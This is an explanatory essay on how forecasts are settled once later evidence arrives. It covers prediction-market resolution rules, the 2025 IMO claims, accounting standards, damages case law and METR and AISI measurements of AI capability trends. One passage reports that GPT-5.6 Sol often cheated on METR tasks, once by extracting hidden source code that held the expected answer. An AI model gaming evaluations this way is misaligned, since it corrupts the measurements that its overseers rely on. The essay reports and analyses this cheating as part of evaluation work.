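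A ranking settles conflicts between sources easily, but it doesn't help if the top source is faulty. Kalshi therefore told its regulator in a 2022 filing that it could name a new source, even after trading had begun, if something undermined the reliability of the old one. That power would be useful in a case like that of the Paris sensor, but it also means traders can't be certain which source will settle their bets.

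If Kalshi decides that an outcome is unresolvable, it can settle the contract at its last traded price, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. The forecast then replaces the missing observation, as the Treasury's fallback value did for October's price index. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a related case in which Kalshi used the last price before a death to settle a contract with about $21.7 million in trading, then proposed adding this practice to its general rulebook. Under such a rule, a trader who paid 40 cents for a contract last traded at 60 cents gets 60 cents, even if she correctly predicted the event and expected a dollar.

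Anyone can propose an answer to a Polymarket question, and Polymarket accepts it after about two hours if nobody objects. An objector must put up a bond, typically $750, and the objection leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, a debate of 24 to 48 hours follows, and then holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote for about two days. A trader with $200 at stake may let a wrong answer pass because she doesn't want to risk $750 on a challenge.

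Each market's rules name a source and cover some unusual cases, and they take precedence over the market's title. Polymarket's *How Are Markets Clarified* adds that the company may issue "additional context" if something unforeseen happens after trading begins. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* reports that voters usually treat these clarifications as authoritative, so the company has a lot of influence over a vote that it doesn't conduct.

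Metaculus relies most on the judgement of its own staff. It decides every final resolution in its competitions at its sole discretion. *Question Writing*, the site's guide for people proposing questions, reserves resolution for administrators, who normally reject any question that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The site's FAQ also allows them to change a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time.

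| | Metaculus | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | Administrators decide | The higher-ranked source counts (football contract) | The market's rules and clarifications apply, and token holders vote if the dispute continues |
| Later revisions | Administrators may correct a mistaken resolution | They don't count after expiration (football contract) | The company did not reverse the Paris payouts |
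| No clear answer | Administrators can annul the question, and nobody gets a score | The last traded price can settle it | Some markets' rules provide for a 50–50 split |
| Appeal | Metaculus has the final say | A committee of Kalshi's board can rule, but DeFi Rate found no independent appeal | Traders can dispute twice before the vote |

### A sale in May and a filing in June

A Polymarket contract let traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large stock of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June the company reported to the American securities regulator that it had sold some between 26 and 31 May. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that drew on reporting by CoinDesk, the filing led to a dispute over roughly $79 million. Polymarket clarified that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify", and the token holders resolved the contract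 as No. A similar contract with a deadline of 30 June resolved as Yes.

The contract needed one date for the sale and another for the proof. A deadline for proof is reasonable because traders' money is tied up until the market pays out. But the rules should state the deadline before anyone trades, because whoever chooses it once there is money on both sides can largely determine the answer.

The contract's No could also easily mislead someone who later used its record to study corporate behaviour. They would conclude that Strategy sold nothing in May, although the company's own filing showed a sale that month.

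### Gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

When a question is about AI, the developer is often the first to report the result and sometimes also graded it. One example is the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Contestants get six problems, each worth up to seven points, over two days, and that year a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points.

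On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the problems under exam conditions, which would be worth 35 points. Three former IMO medallists had graded the proofs for the company, and OpenAI published them. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also scored 35 points. IMO coordinators had graded those proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

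Both results were exactly at the gold threshold, so losing one point would have made either a silver. A DeepMind researcher argued that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking guidelines, which were not public. His argument had merit for the official score, but it was only weak evidence against the mathematics in OpenAI's proofs, which anyone could read and check for mistakes.

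Dolinar also said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used or whether people had helped. The official grade therefore established only that the proofs were correct.

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked about each company's system, with a deadline of 31 July. The answer would have depended on the wording.

| What had to happen | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
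|---|---|---|
| The developer reports a gold-medal score | Yes | Yes |
| IMO coordinators give the proofs a gold-medal score | No | Yes |
| The IMO confirms that nobody helped the system | No | No |
| The IMO awards the system a medal | No | No |

A forecast of an 80% chance that AI would "reach gold level" could have scored well or badly on the same proofs, depending on how that phrase was interpreted. If the deadline had been 20 July, people would also have disputed whether DeepMind's official score had to be public by then or whether the proofs only had to be finished.

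Careful wording prevents many of these disputes, but question writers can't anticipate every way a company might test its system. Another solution is to appoint judges in advance. Some forecasters set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer researchers with technical expertise who would resolve difficult questions for any forecasting project.

### Wrong answers and the scores of AI forecasters

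Developers test how well AI systems forecast, using questions from platforms such as Metaculus. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a scoring rule as a function that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. The rule uses the recorded outcome, so a wrong resolution gives every forecaster a wrong score.

Wrongly recorded outcomes do the most damage to the scores of confident forecasters who were right. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the recorded outcome, and scores closer to zero are better. Suppose two AI systems forecast 20 events, all of which happen. One system gives each event a 98% chance and the other gives each 80%. The table shows their average scores if the platform records some of the events as not having happened.

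| Outcomes recorded wrongly | System that said 98% | System that said 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| 1 of 20 | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| 2 of 20 | −0.41 | −0.36 |

Two mistakes in the platform's answers are enough to put the worse forecaster ahead. So if the platform later corrects its answers, the developers should recalculate every system's score from its stored forecasts. Correcting only the score of the system whose developer complained would bias the comparison.

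Training a system on such questions causes a subtler problem. If 5% of outcomes are wrong at random, the best forecast of the *recorded* outcome for an event with a 99% chance is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1%.

A system rewarded for its score would learn to forecast 94%, which would seem underconfident to a user who wanted to know about the event itself. If the mistakes have a pattern, the system can learn the pattern too. On a platform that always rejects late confirmation, it should give a low probability to a sale in the last days of May, even when it estimates that the company will almost certainly sell.

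Annulling a doubtful question avoids a wrong score, but it can distort the comparison. Questions are probably more likely to become doubtful when something happens that their writers didn't expect. Annulling them would then remove the cases in which a cautious system was right to be unsure.

### What a company may learn after its year ends

Company accounts have to give figures for a particular date, and some of those figures are forecasts. For example, the value of an unpaid bill depends on how much the customer will pay. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules companies in many countries follow, deals with late evidence in *International Accounting Standard 10 Events after the Reporting Period* (IAS 10). The standard covers the weeks between the end of the financial year and the day the company authorises its accounts for issue.

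If something in that period provides evidence of conditions that already existed at the year's end, the company must adjust its figures. If it reflects conditions that arose afterwards, the company must leave the figures alone and, if the matter is material, describe it in a note with an estimate of its financial effect. (If the company can't estimate the effect, it has to say so.)

If a court settlement after the year's end confirms that a company already owed money at that date, the company adjusts its accounts. A fire that destroys its factory in January doesn't change the factory's value in December, and a later fall in share prices doesn't change what its investments were worth then. If the investments were worth €500,000 on 31 December and €400,000 when the company authorised its accounts, the accounts normally still show €500,000.

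Once a company has issued its accounts, the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8) distinguishes a changed estimate from an error. When an estimate changes because of new circumstances or new information, the company records the effect in the current year and, where relevant, future years. An error occurs when the company failed to use, or misused, reliable information that was available when it authorised the earlier accounts and that it could reasonably have been expected to obtain. If the error is material, the company restates the old figures.

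Suppose a flour merchant ends its financial year on 31 December and authorises its accounts on 18 March. A bakery owes it €100,000. The merchant's credit manager expects to lose €20,000 of this, so the draft accounts show the debt at €80,000. The bakery then goes bankrupt, and the merchant will recover only €30,000. The table shows what happens to the extra €50,000 loss.

| What the merchant learns, and when | Debt in last year's accounts | Year that bears the extra €50,000 loss |
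|---|---|---|
| 10 February: the bakery is bankrupt after failing for months | €30,000 | Last year |
| 10 February: the bakery was sound in December, but a fire in January ruined it | €80,000, with a note if the loss is material | This year |
| 10 April: the bakery is bankrupt after failing for months, which the merchant could not have known in March | €80,000 | This year |
| 10 April: the same, but a letter from December admitting that the bakery could pay only €30,000 has been lying unread in the merchant's office | €80,000, restated as €30,000 if the error is material | Last year |

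The bakery's failure had the same causes whether the merchant heard of it on 10 February or 10 April, but only the earlier news changes last year's figure. The cut-off is 18 March, when the accounts were authorised. That date is somewhat arbitrary, but without a cut-off the merchant could never finish its accounts. The IASB requires companies to disclose the authorisation date so that readers know the accounts don't reflect later events.

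Accountants would also have treated the Strategy filing differently from Polymarket. If the company's financial year had ended on 31 May, its accounts would have had to include the May sales shown in the 1 June filing, because the filing was evidence of what had already happened by the year's end.

The rule on new conditions has one major exception. Accounts normally assume that the company will stay in business. If the January fire had hit the flour merchant and left it no realistic alternative to closing, the merchant could not prepare December's accounts on that assumption, even though nothing was wrong in December. The IASB considers the effect of closure too pervasive to deal with in a note or by adjusting a few figures.

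The IASB prohibits companies from using hindsight when they correct an old error. In its example, a company miscalculated what it owed its employees for accumulated sick leave. By the time the company corrects this, it knows that the following year had an unusually severe influenza season, but it must disregard that.

Suppose the company in the example had expected its staff to take 400 days of accumulated leave, at €200 a day, but someone typed 40 days into the spreadsheet, so the accounts showed €8,000. The next winter, because of the influenza, the staff took 700 days, which cost €140,000. The corrected figure for the original year is €80,000. The extra €60,000 belongs to the following year, because nobody could have included it in a sound estimate at the time.

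Once an outcome is known, people can't always reconstruct what someone would have estimated beforehand. The IASB recognises this for some estimates, such as valuations that rely heavily on inputs that can't be observed in a market. If a company can't objectively separate the information it would have had in an earlier period from what it learned later, it doesn't restate that period. It corrects the figures from the earliest date for which it can.

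### Damages and what happened after the breach

A court that awards damages for a broken contract tries to put the victim where she would have been if the other side had kept its promise. That usually requires a forecast, since the promised events never took place. But a case can take years, and by the time the court rules, some of what the parties could only guess at has happened.

*Bwllfa and Merthyr Dare Steam Collieries v Pontypridd Waterworks* (1903) raised the same problem in a claim for compensation under a statute. A Welsh water company used its legal powers to stop a colliery from mining coal near its waterworks, and had to pay for the loss. The price of coal then rose before an arbitrator fixed the amount. Lord Macnaghten asked why the arbitrator should "guess when he can calculate", and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed him to take the rise into account.

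The choice can change the amount a great deal. Suppose the water company stopped the colliery from mining 10,000 tons, when the colliery expected a profit of 2 shillings a ton. The forecast loss was £1,000. If the price rise would have increased the profit to 6 shillings a ton, the actual loss was £3,000.

In *Sinclair Refining Co. v. Jenkins Petroleum Process Co.* (1933), the US Supreme Court considered Sinclair's broken promise to give Jenkins a patent on an improvement in oil refining. The patent had no market price, so Jenkins wanted to find out how much Sinclair had used the invention since the breach. Sinclair objected that damages depended on the value at the time of the breach. Justice Cardozo accepted that date but wrote that, after years have passed, experience is "available to correct uncertain prophecy", and he let Jenkins use the later evidence.

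Cardozo's reasoning resembles the accountants' rule for evidence of earlier conditions. The invention was already useful on the day of the breach, and its later use showed how useful. The match isn't perfect, because an unexpected boom in motoring would also increase the use of a refining patent. A court that relied on later use without allowing for the boom would count some later good luck as part of the original value.

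The House of Lords went further in *Golden Strait Corp. v. Nippon Yusen Kubishka Kaisha* (2007), known as *The Golden Victory* after the ship. A Japanese shipping company had chartered the vessel until at least 6 December 2005 but returned it on 14 December 2001. Three days later the owners accepted that the contract was over, and they claimed damages for the remaining four years. The contract allowed the charterer to cancel if war broke out between certain countries, including the United States and Iraq. War between those two countries began in March 2003, before the arbitrator had assessed the damages, and he accepted that the charterer would have cancelled.

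The arbitrator therefore awarded nothing for the time after the war began. The House of Lords upheld his decision by three votes to two. The ruling reduced the period for damages from 1,450 days to about 458. The majority reasoned that the owners would have lost the charter in 2003 anyway, so compensation for the later years would have left them better off than if the charterer had kept its promise.

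An accountant valuing the charter in December 2001 would have left out the war, even if it had broken out before the accounts were ready, because it was a new condition. Lord Bingham, who dissented, similarly thought the owners were entitled to what the charter was worth on the day they lost it. The charter then had almost four years to run, and the arbitrator had described war at that time as "merely a possibility". If the charterer had paid promptly, the case would have been over before the war began. Lord Bingham also thought that businesses needed certainty about their legal position, and that the majority's rule would leave every claim open to change by later events.

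Lord Mance had already answered part of this in the Court of Appeal, reasoning that the war clause meant the owners never had a contract that was certain to last four years, so they could not lose that certainty. Lord Bingham replied that a market can price an uncertain contract, and that on the arbitrator's findings the risk of war had not affected this one's value.

Suppose someone destroys your €2 lottery ticket the day before the draw, and its numbers turn out to lose. On Lord Bingham's approach you have lost €2, but on the majority's you have lost nothing. Most people would probably want the €2, but they might prefer the majority's approach if the numbers had won a million. A court can't fairly use hindsight only when it lowers the compensation, and in *Bwllfa* hindsight raised it.

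If the forecast is accurate, the two approaches cost the same on average. Suppose the shipowners lost $10,000 for each day without the charter, and that in December 2001 there was a 10% chance that war would end it in March 2003. The damages are then as follows:

- without a war, $10,000 × 1,450 = $14.5 million
- with the war, $10,000 × 458 = $4.6 million
- valued in December 2001, 0.9 × 14.5 + 0.1 × 4.6 = $13.5 million

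Critics of the decision worry that it encourages a company that has broken a contract to drag out the case and hope for a lucky event. With these figures, a company that could settle for $13.5 million would gain nothing on average by waiting, since it would have a 90% chance of paying about $1 million more and a 10% chance of paying $8.9 million less. The critics' concern is most justified when the early valuation ignores the risk of war. The owners then demand the full $14.5 million, so waiting can only help the company, apart from interest and legal costs.

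### The wheat that could not be shipped

In *Bunge SA v Nidera BV* (2015), the UK Supreme Court applied the same principle to a single sale. Bunge had agreed to sell Nidera about 25,000 tonnes of Russian wheat, for shipment between 23 and 30 August 2010. On 5 August Russia announced a ban on wheat exports from the 15th. Bunge declared the contract cancelled on the 9th, before it was entitled to. Nidera treated this as a breach and ended the contract on the 11th. The next day Bunge offered to reinstate it, but Nidera refused and claimed damages.

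By 11 August the market price was $122.50 a tonne above the contract price, a difference of $3,062,500 in total. But the ban was still in force when the wheat was due, so the contract would have ended without any delivery. A trade appeal board and two courts awarded Nidera, the buyer, the full amount. The Supreme Court unanimously reduced the award to nominal damages of $5 because the breach had cost Nidera nothing.

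Judges still ignore some later facts. The UK Supreme Court explained that once a court has determined the right date for the market price, later changes in that price are irrelevant. This is because a buyer who can get the same goods elsewhere can limit her loss by buying them at that date. If she waits and the price rises, the extra loss results from her own decision. The colliery in *Bwllfa* had no such option, because it couldn't buy another seam of coal to replace the one it had to leave in the ground.

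RPC's *Not just a question of timing* reports that Lord Sumption called certainty "undoubtedly important" but thought the lower courts had given it too much weight compared with fairness. He also accepted that parties could choose certainty in their contract, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. The clause in this contract fixed how to value the wheat but did not clearly exclude later events that would have prevented delivery. Companies that want Lord Bingham's rule can therefore write into their contract that damages depend only on what was known at the date of the breach.

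This seems the best solution for companies that draft their own contracts. They can choose between a quick, predictable figure and a more accurate one before a dispute, when neither side knows which would be cheaper. For everyone else, the majority's rule is a reasonable default, since damages are meant to compensate for an actual loss. The rule's main weakness is that the outcome can depend on how long a case takes.

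### Correcting a figure and blaming the forecaster

Bunge correctly forecast that the ban would stop the shipment. It was still in breach because it cancelled before the contract allowed, and the accuracy of its forecast affected only how much it had to pay. The company that chartered the *Golden Victory* did not have to foresee the war to benefit from it. In both cases the court judged the conduct by what the contract required at the time and used later facts to measure the loss.

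Accountants make the same distinction. When the flour merchant lowers the debt to €30,000 in February, it corrects the figure without implying that the credit manager did anything wrong, since she may have used all the information she could reasonably have obtained in December. The unread letter is different because the information was in the office. The IPCC's error protocol also makes this distinction.

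A good outcome doesn't excuse carelessness either. Suppose a rival rescues the bakery and pays its debts in full. Last year's €80,000 then looks too pessimistic to someone who sees only the final payment, but the manager still overlooked a letter that should have made her expect a much larger loss.

People have reasons to blur the distinction between errors and revised estimates in both directions. A manager who has made an error would rather call it a revised estimate, because the €50,000 loss would then move from last year's accounts into this year's and she would avoid an embarrassing restatement. If her employer treats every revised estimate as an error, she has a reason to leave a doubtful figure unchanged for as long as she can.

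To tell an error from a revised estimate, an auditor needs to know what information the manager had when the merchant authorised its accounts on 18 March. A dated copy of her estimate, with the evidence behind it, would show this. Her memory is less reliable, because by April she knows that the bakery failed, and its troubles may seem to have been obvious all along.

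## Forecasts of AI progress against later measurements

Forecasters of AI progress usually publish dated copies of their forecasts, and measurements follow within months. Checking the forecasts is still often difficult because AI systems keep becoming too capable for the tests to measure.

Organisations that track AI have mostly responded case by case when a measurement contradicts a forecast, whereas airport forecasters have a table of thresholds for amending theirs. The organisations can change the forecast, the test behind the measurement, or both.

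### How METR measures a time horizon

Many of these forecasts use a measure invented by METR, an American research non-profit. METR gives AI systems software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in the person's time, that it should have a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 12 hours, since systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

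For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates. These people start with little background, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, not someone who already knows the project. METR then runs the system several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

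chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the task's length for a person, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which roughly match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The system should then complete about 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is only about 70 minutes.

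The same proportional increase in task length can represent different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

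### The seven-month trend and Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic had just released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 60 minutes, and it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, the trend gives a forecast of

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours.

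METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a long-run doubling time of 196 days, which would raise the forecast to 3.4 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, 3.8 times the first forecast. Horizons had to double every 97 days to grow from 60 minutes to 12 hours.

The measurement and the forecast's starting value are both uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and the starting value could be off by a factor of about two. If the two errors are independent, we can combine them on a logarithmic scale, as in the thermometer case. The measurement would then fall outside the usual 95% range if it were more than about 3.1 times the forecast. The actual ratio is 3.8, which is somewhat outside that range, but this calculation doesn't allow for any error in the doubling time.

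The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 also depends on how METR analyses the results, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Treatment of the results | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March 2026 fix | 11 h 59 min |
| As if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
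| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, oddly, better performance gives a lower score. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower to fit those failures. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

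METR fixed a similar fault on 3 March 2026. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This corrected the observation, so anyone who had scored a forecast against the February figures needed to score it again.

Every figure in the table is above the forecast of 3.2 hours, so the seven-month trend was probably too slow. We are much less sure how much too slow it was, because the lowest figure is only 1.7 times the forecast, and ordinary errors could easily produce a gap of that size.

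The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If METR overestimates every task's length by half, for instance, the horizons of old and new models are inflated by the same factor, so the error cancels when we compare them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the error grow with task length and distort the trend too.

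According to *METR time horizons*, METR's original report also noted that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024, every three to five months, though only six data points supported this. Those rates give a forecast of 5 to 14 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes the measured 12. The forecast therefore failed because METR chose the longer record over the more recent one. That choice was defensible in March 2025, since a trend through six noisy points often disappears when another is added.

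For most of 2025, the measurements could not distinguish a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one. In November, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it an on-trend improvement. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a seven-month doubling time gives about two and a half hours for that date and a four-month doubling time gives about four and a half. Both are inside the range, so the result was consistent with either trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes the same problem with older models, since the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially although 15 months separate the models.

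Some forecasters changed their minds quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revises forecasts for 2026 that its author, a METR employee, had made a month earlier. At the time of those forecasts, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In light of new evidence, the author called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, but left the original forecast public.

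### A cyber trend revised within three months

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tracks time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, a figure the government published in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time fell to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

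Two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either rate implied. AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had checked that the 4.7-month figure didn't depend on any single earlier model, and leaving out any one of them gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

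AISI's caution about the two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, was reasonable because its test could barely measure them. The test had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and completed the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The limit understates what the models can do, but AISI kept it for its trend because it made old and new models comparable, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

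AISI advised organisations to invest in basic security immediately, before the trend was clear, because that advice was sound whether the doubling time was four months or eight. Aviation forecasters face a similar choice when they decide whether a drop in the cloud will last. Unlike them, AISI did not specify what further result would make it declare a new trend.

Other estimates support the faster rate, though their exact figures differ. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. All three estimates use METR's general method and many of the same models, so they are not independent confirmations.

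By December, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. The British AI minister said the test had originally been expected to remain unsolved until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

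The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow. The result clearly contradicts the expectation that the test would last into 2027. It is a poor basis for a new doubling time, because if one generation of models never breaks the network and the next always does, there is no measured length between the two. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and left the network without human defenders, so it measured the models' ability rather than whether their attacks would succeed against real companies.

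### Measurements that cannot decide

METR has the same shortage of hard tasks. Its expanded set of January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured how long humans took on only five of those. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated.

METR could say only that the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five tasks were 16 hours or longer. The horizon is therefore near the limit of what the tasks can measure, but the result can still rule out a slow forecast. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, doubling every seven months would give about 4 hours by April 2026, well below the interval. Doubling every four months would give about 10 hours, and doubling every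 three months about 22, both within the interval.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, was even harder to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
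|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The seven-month trend implies about 5.1 hours by then, just inside the first interval and far below the second. Whether this model's result fits the trend therefore depends on the rule for handling cheating.

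METR applied its standard rule but considered none of the three numbers robust. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR thus trusted the forecast over the observation. That was sensible for judging the model, but it would be circular to then count the model as evidence that the trend had held.

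By August 2026 METR had published no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. This protects readers from bad measurements, but estimates are hardest to stand behind for models near the limit of what the test can measure, and those estimates would best distinguish a fast trend from a very fast one.

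### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's critics make the more basic objection that it uses the wrong tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that software scores the answers, the tasks involve no other people or agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR concedes much of the first point and has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR (2026) includes a note by one of the original paper's main authors, who thought many readers had overstated the precision of the measurements and drawn conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

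Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research work than METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario imply. He also argues that the gap is widening and that forecasters should now rely on the real-world data.

OpenAI's reported success rates are much lower than a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would imply. A system with that horizon would pass about 70% of METR's three-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

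Whether the gap is also widening depends on the success rate we choose. If we fit METR's type of curve to those four percentages, with a typical length for each group, we get roughly the following.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Measured by the length of task they could finish with 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as METR's trend. At 80% success they hardly improved, which fits Naam's claim, based on the 80% rate. The 80% figures are much less certain because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups. Still, the disagreement seems to be partly about reliability, because the agents got much better at sometimes finishing a long task but only slightly better at nearly always finishing a short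 one.

Naam is right that OpenAI's data are the better guide to how much research an agent can do at OpenAI. But they don't show that METR measured performance on its own tasks incorrectly. The mistake is to use a forecast of performance on METR's tasks as a forecast of how much research an agent can do at OpenAI.

METR has since changed its measurements in a way that partly addresses Naam's concern. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff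 judged none of the designs useful.

### Developers who expected to be faster

A forecast of what AI can do differs from a forecast of what happens when people use it. METR tested forecasts about use in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

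Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Economists forecast a reduction of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

The trial is stronger evidence than the developers' impressions because random assignment lets it compare similar tasks done by the same people. The usual objections are that the result may not generalize. These developers knew their projects extremely well and so had less to gain from help. Most had little practice with Cursor, and 16 people is a small group however many tasks they do. METR itself warned against applying the result to other developers or later tools. The forecasts were still wrong, since the developers and the experts were predicting the result of this trial, not AI's effect on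 software work in general.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

The follow-up had a selection problem that the first trial had largely avoided. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, if AI halved the time for half of all tasks and did nothing for the rest, it would save 25% overall, assuming the tasks were equally long. If developers held back three-fifths of the tasks it helped with, the measured saving would fall to 14%. METR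 thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it considered the data very weak evidence of how much faster and decided to redesign the experiment.

The developers' misjudgement is also a reason to treat later claims with care. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Yet the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures measure different things, because an employee can finish her own part quickly and still wait for computers or colleagues.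 Even so, the index is safer for testing a forecast.

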